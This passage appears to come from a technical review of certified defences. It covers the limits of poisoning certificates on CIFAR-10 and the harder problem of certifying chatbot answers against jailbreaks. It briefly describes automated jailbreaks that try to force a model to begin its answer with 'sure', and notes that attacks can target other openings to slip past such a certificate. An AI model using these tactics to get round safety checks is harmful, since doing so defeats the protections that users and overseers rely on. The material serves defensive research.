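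Computing certificates for CIFAR-10 required training 10,000 classifiers, which took 1.7 days on one graphics card at 15 seconds each. Clean accuracy ranged from 92% to 58%, depending on the noise.

The radius limits the sum of the ℓ2 changes to all the training images. Hong and colleagues highlight a radius of 0.1. Shifting every value in a single CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 changes it by 1.74, so the certificate doesn't cover even one image altered that much. In their experiments, the defence did far better than the certificate guarantees, empirically cutting the success of seven known attacks to between 0% and 16%, often with only one trained model.

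### Labels and free-form answers

All these certificates concern a label. A chatbot's answer is harder to certify because noisy copies of a question can each produce a differently worded answer, leaving no majority. Researchers have mostly tried to reduce the answer to something that can be counted. For mathematical word problems, Wang and colleagues compare only the final number.

Chen and colleagues describe two other reductions. One certifies that the answer won't begin with "sure", the opening that many automated jailbreaks try to force, but an attack can aim for a different opening. The other passes each answer to a judge that labels it safe or unsafe, and certifies the probability of a safe answer. This could work for any property a judge can check, including whether code is correct, but the guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy. Chen and colleagues expect it to be difficult in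 practice and ran their certification experiments on detectors instead.

A detector can raise an alarm when a tiny share of masked copies look harmful, but an answer should be safe nearly every time. To guarantee a 90% chance of a safe answer after a single token is replaced, each token must be masked at least 90% of the time, and few questions can be answered with that much text missing.
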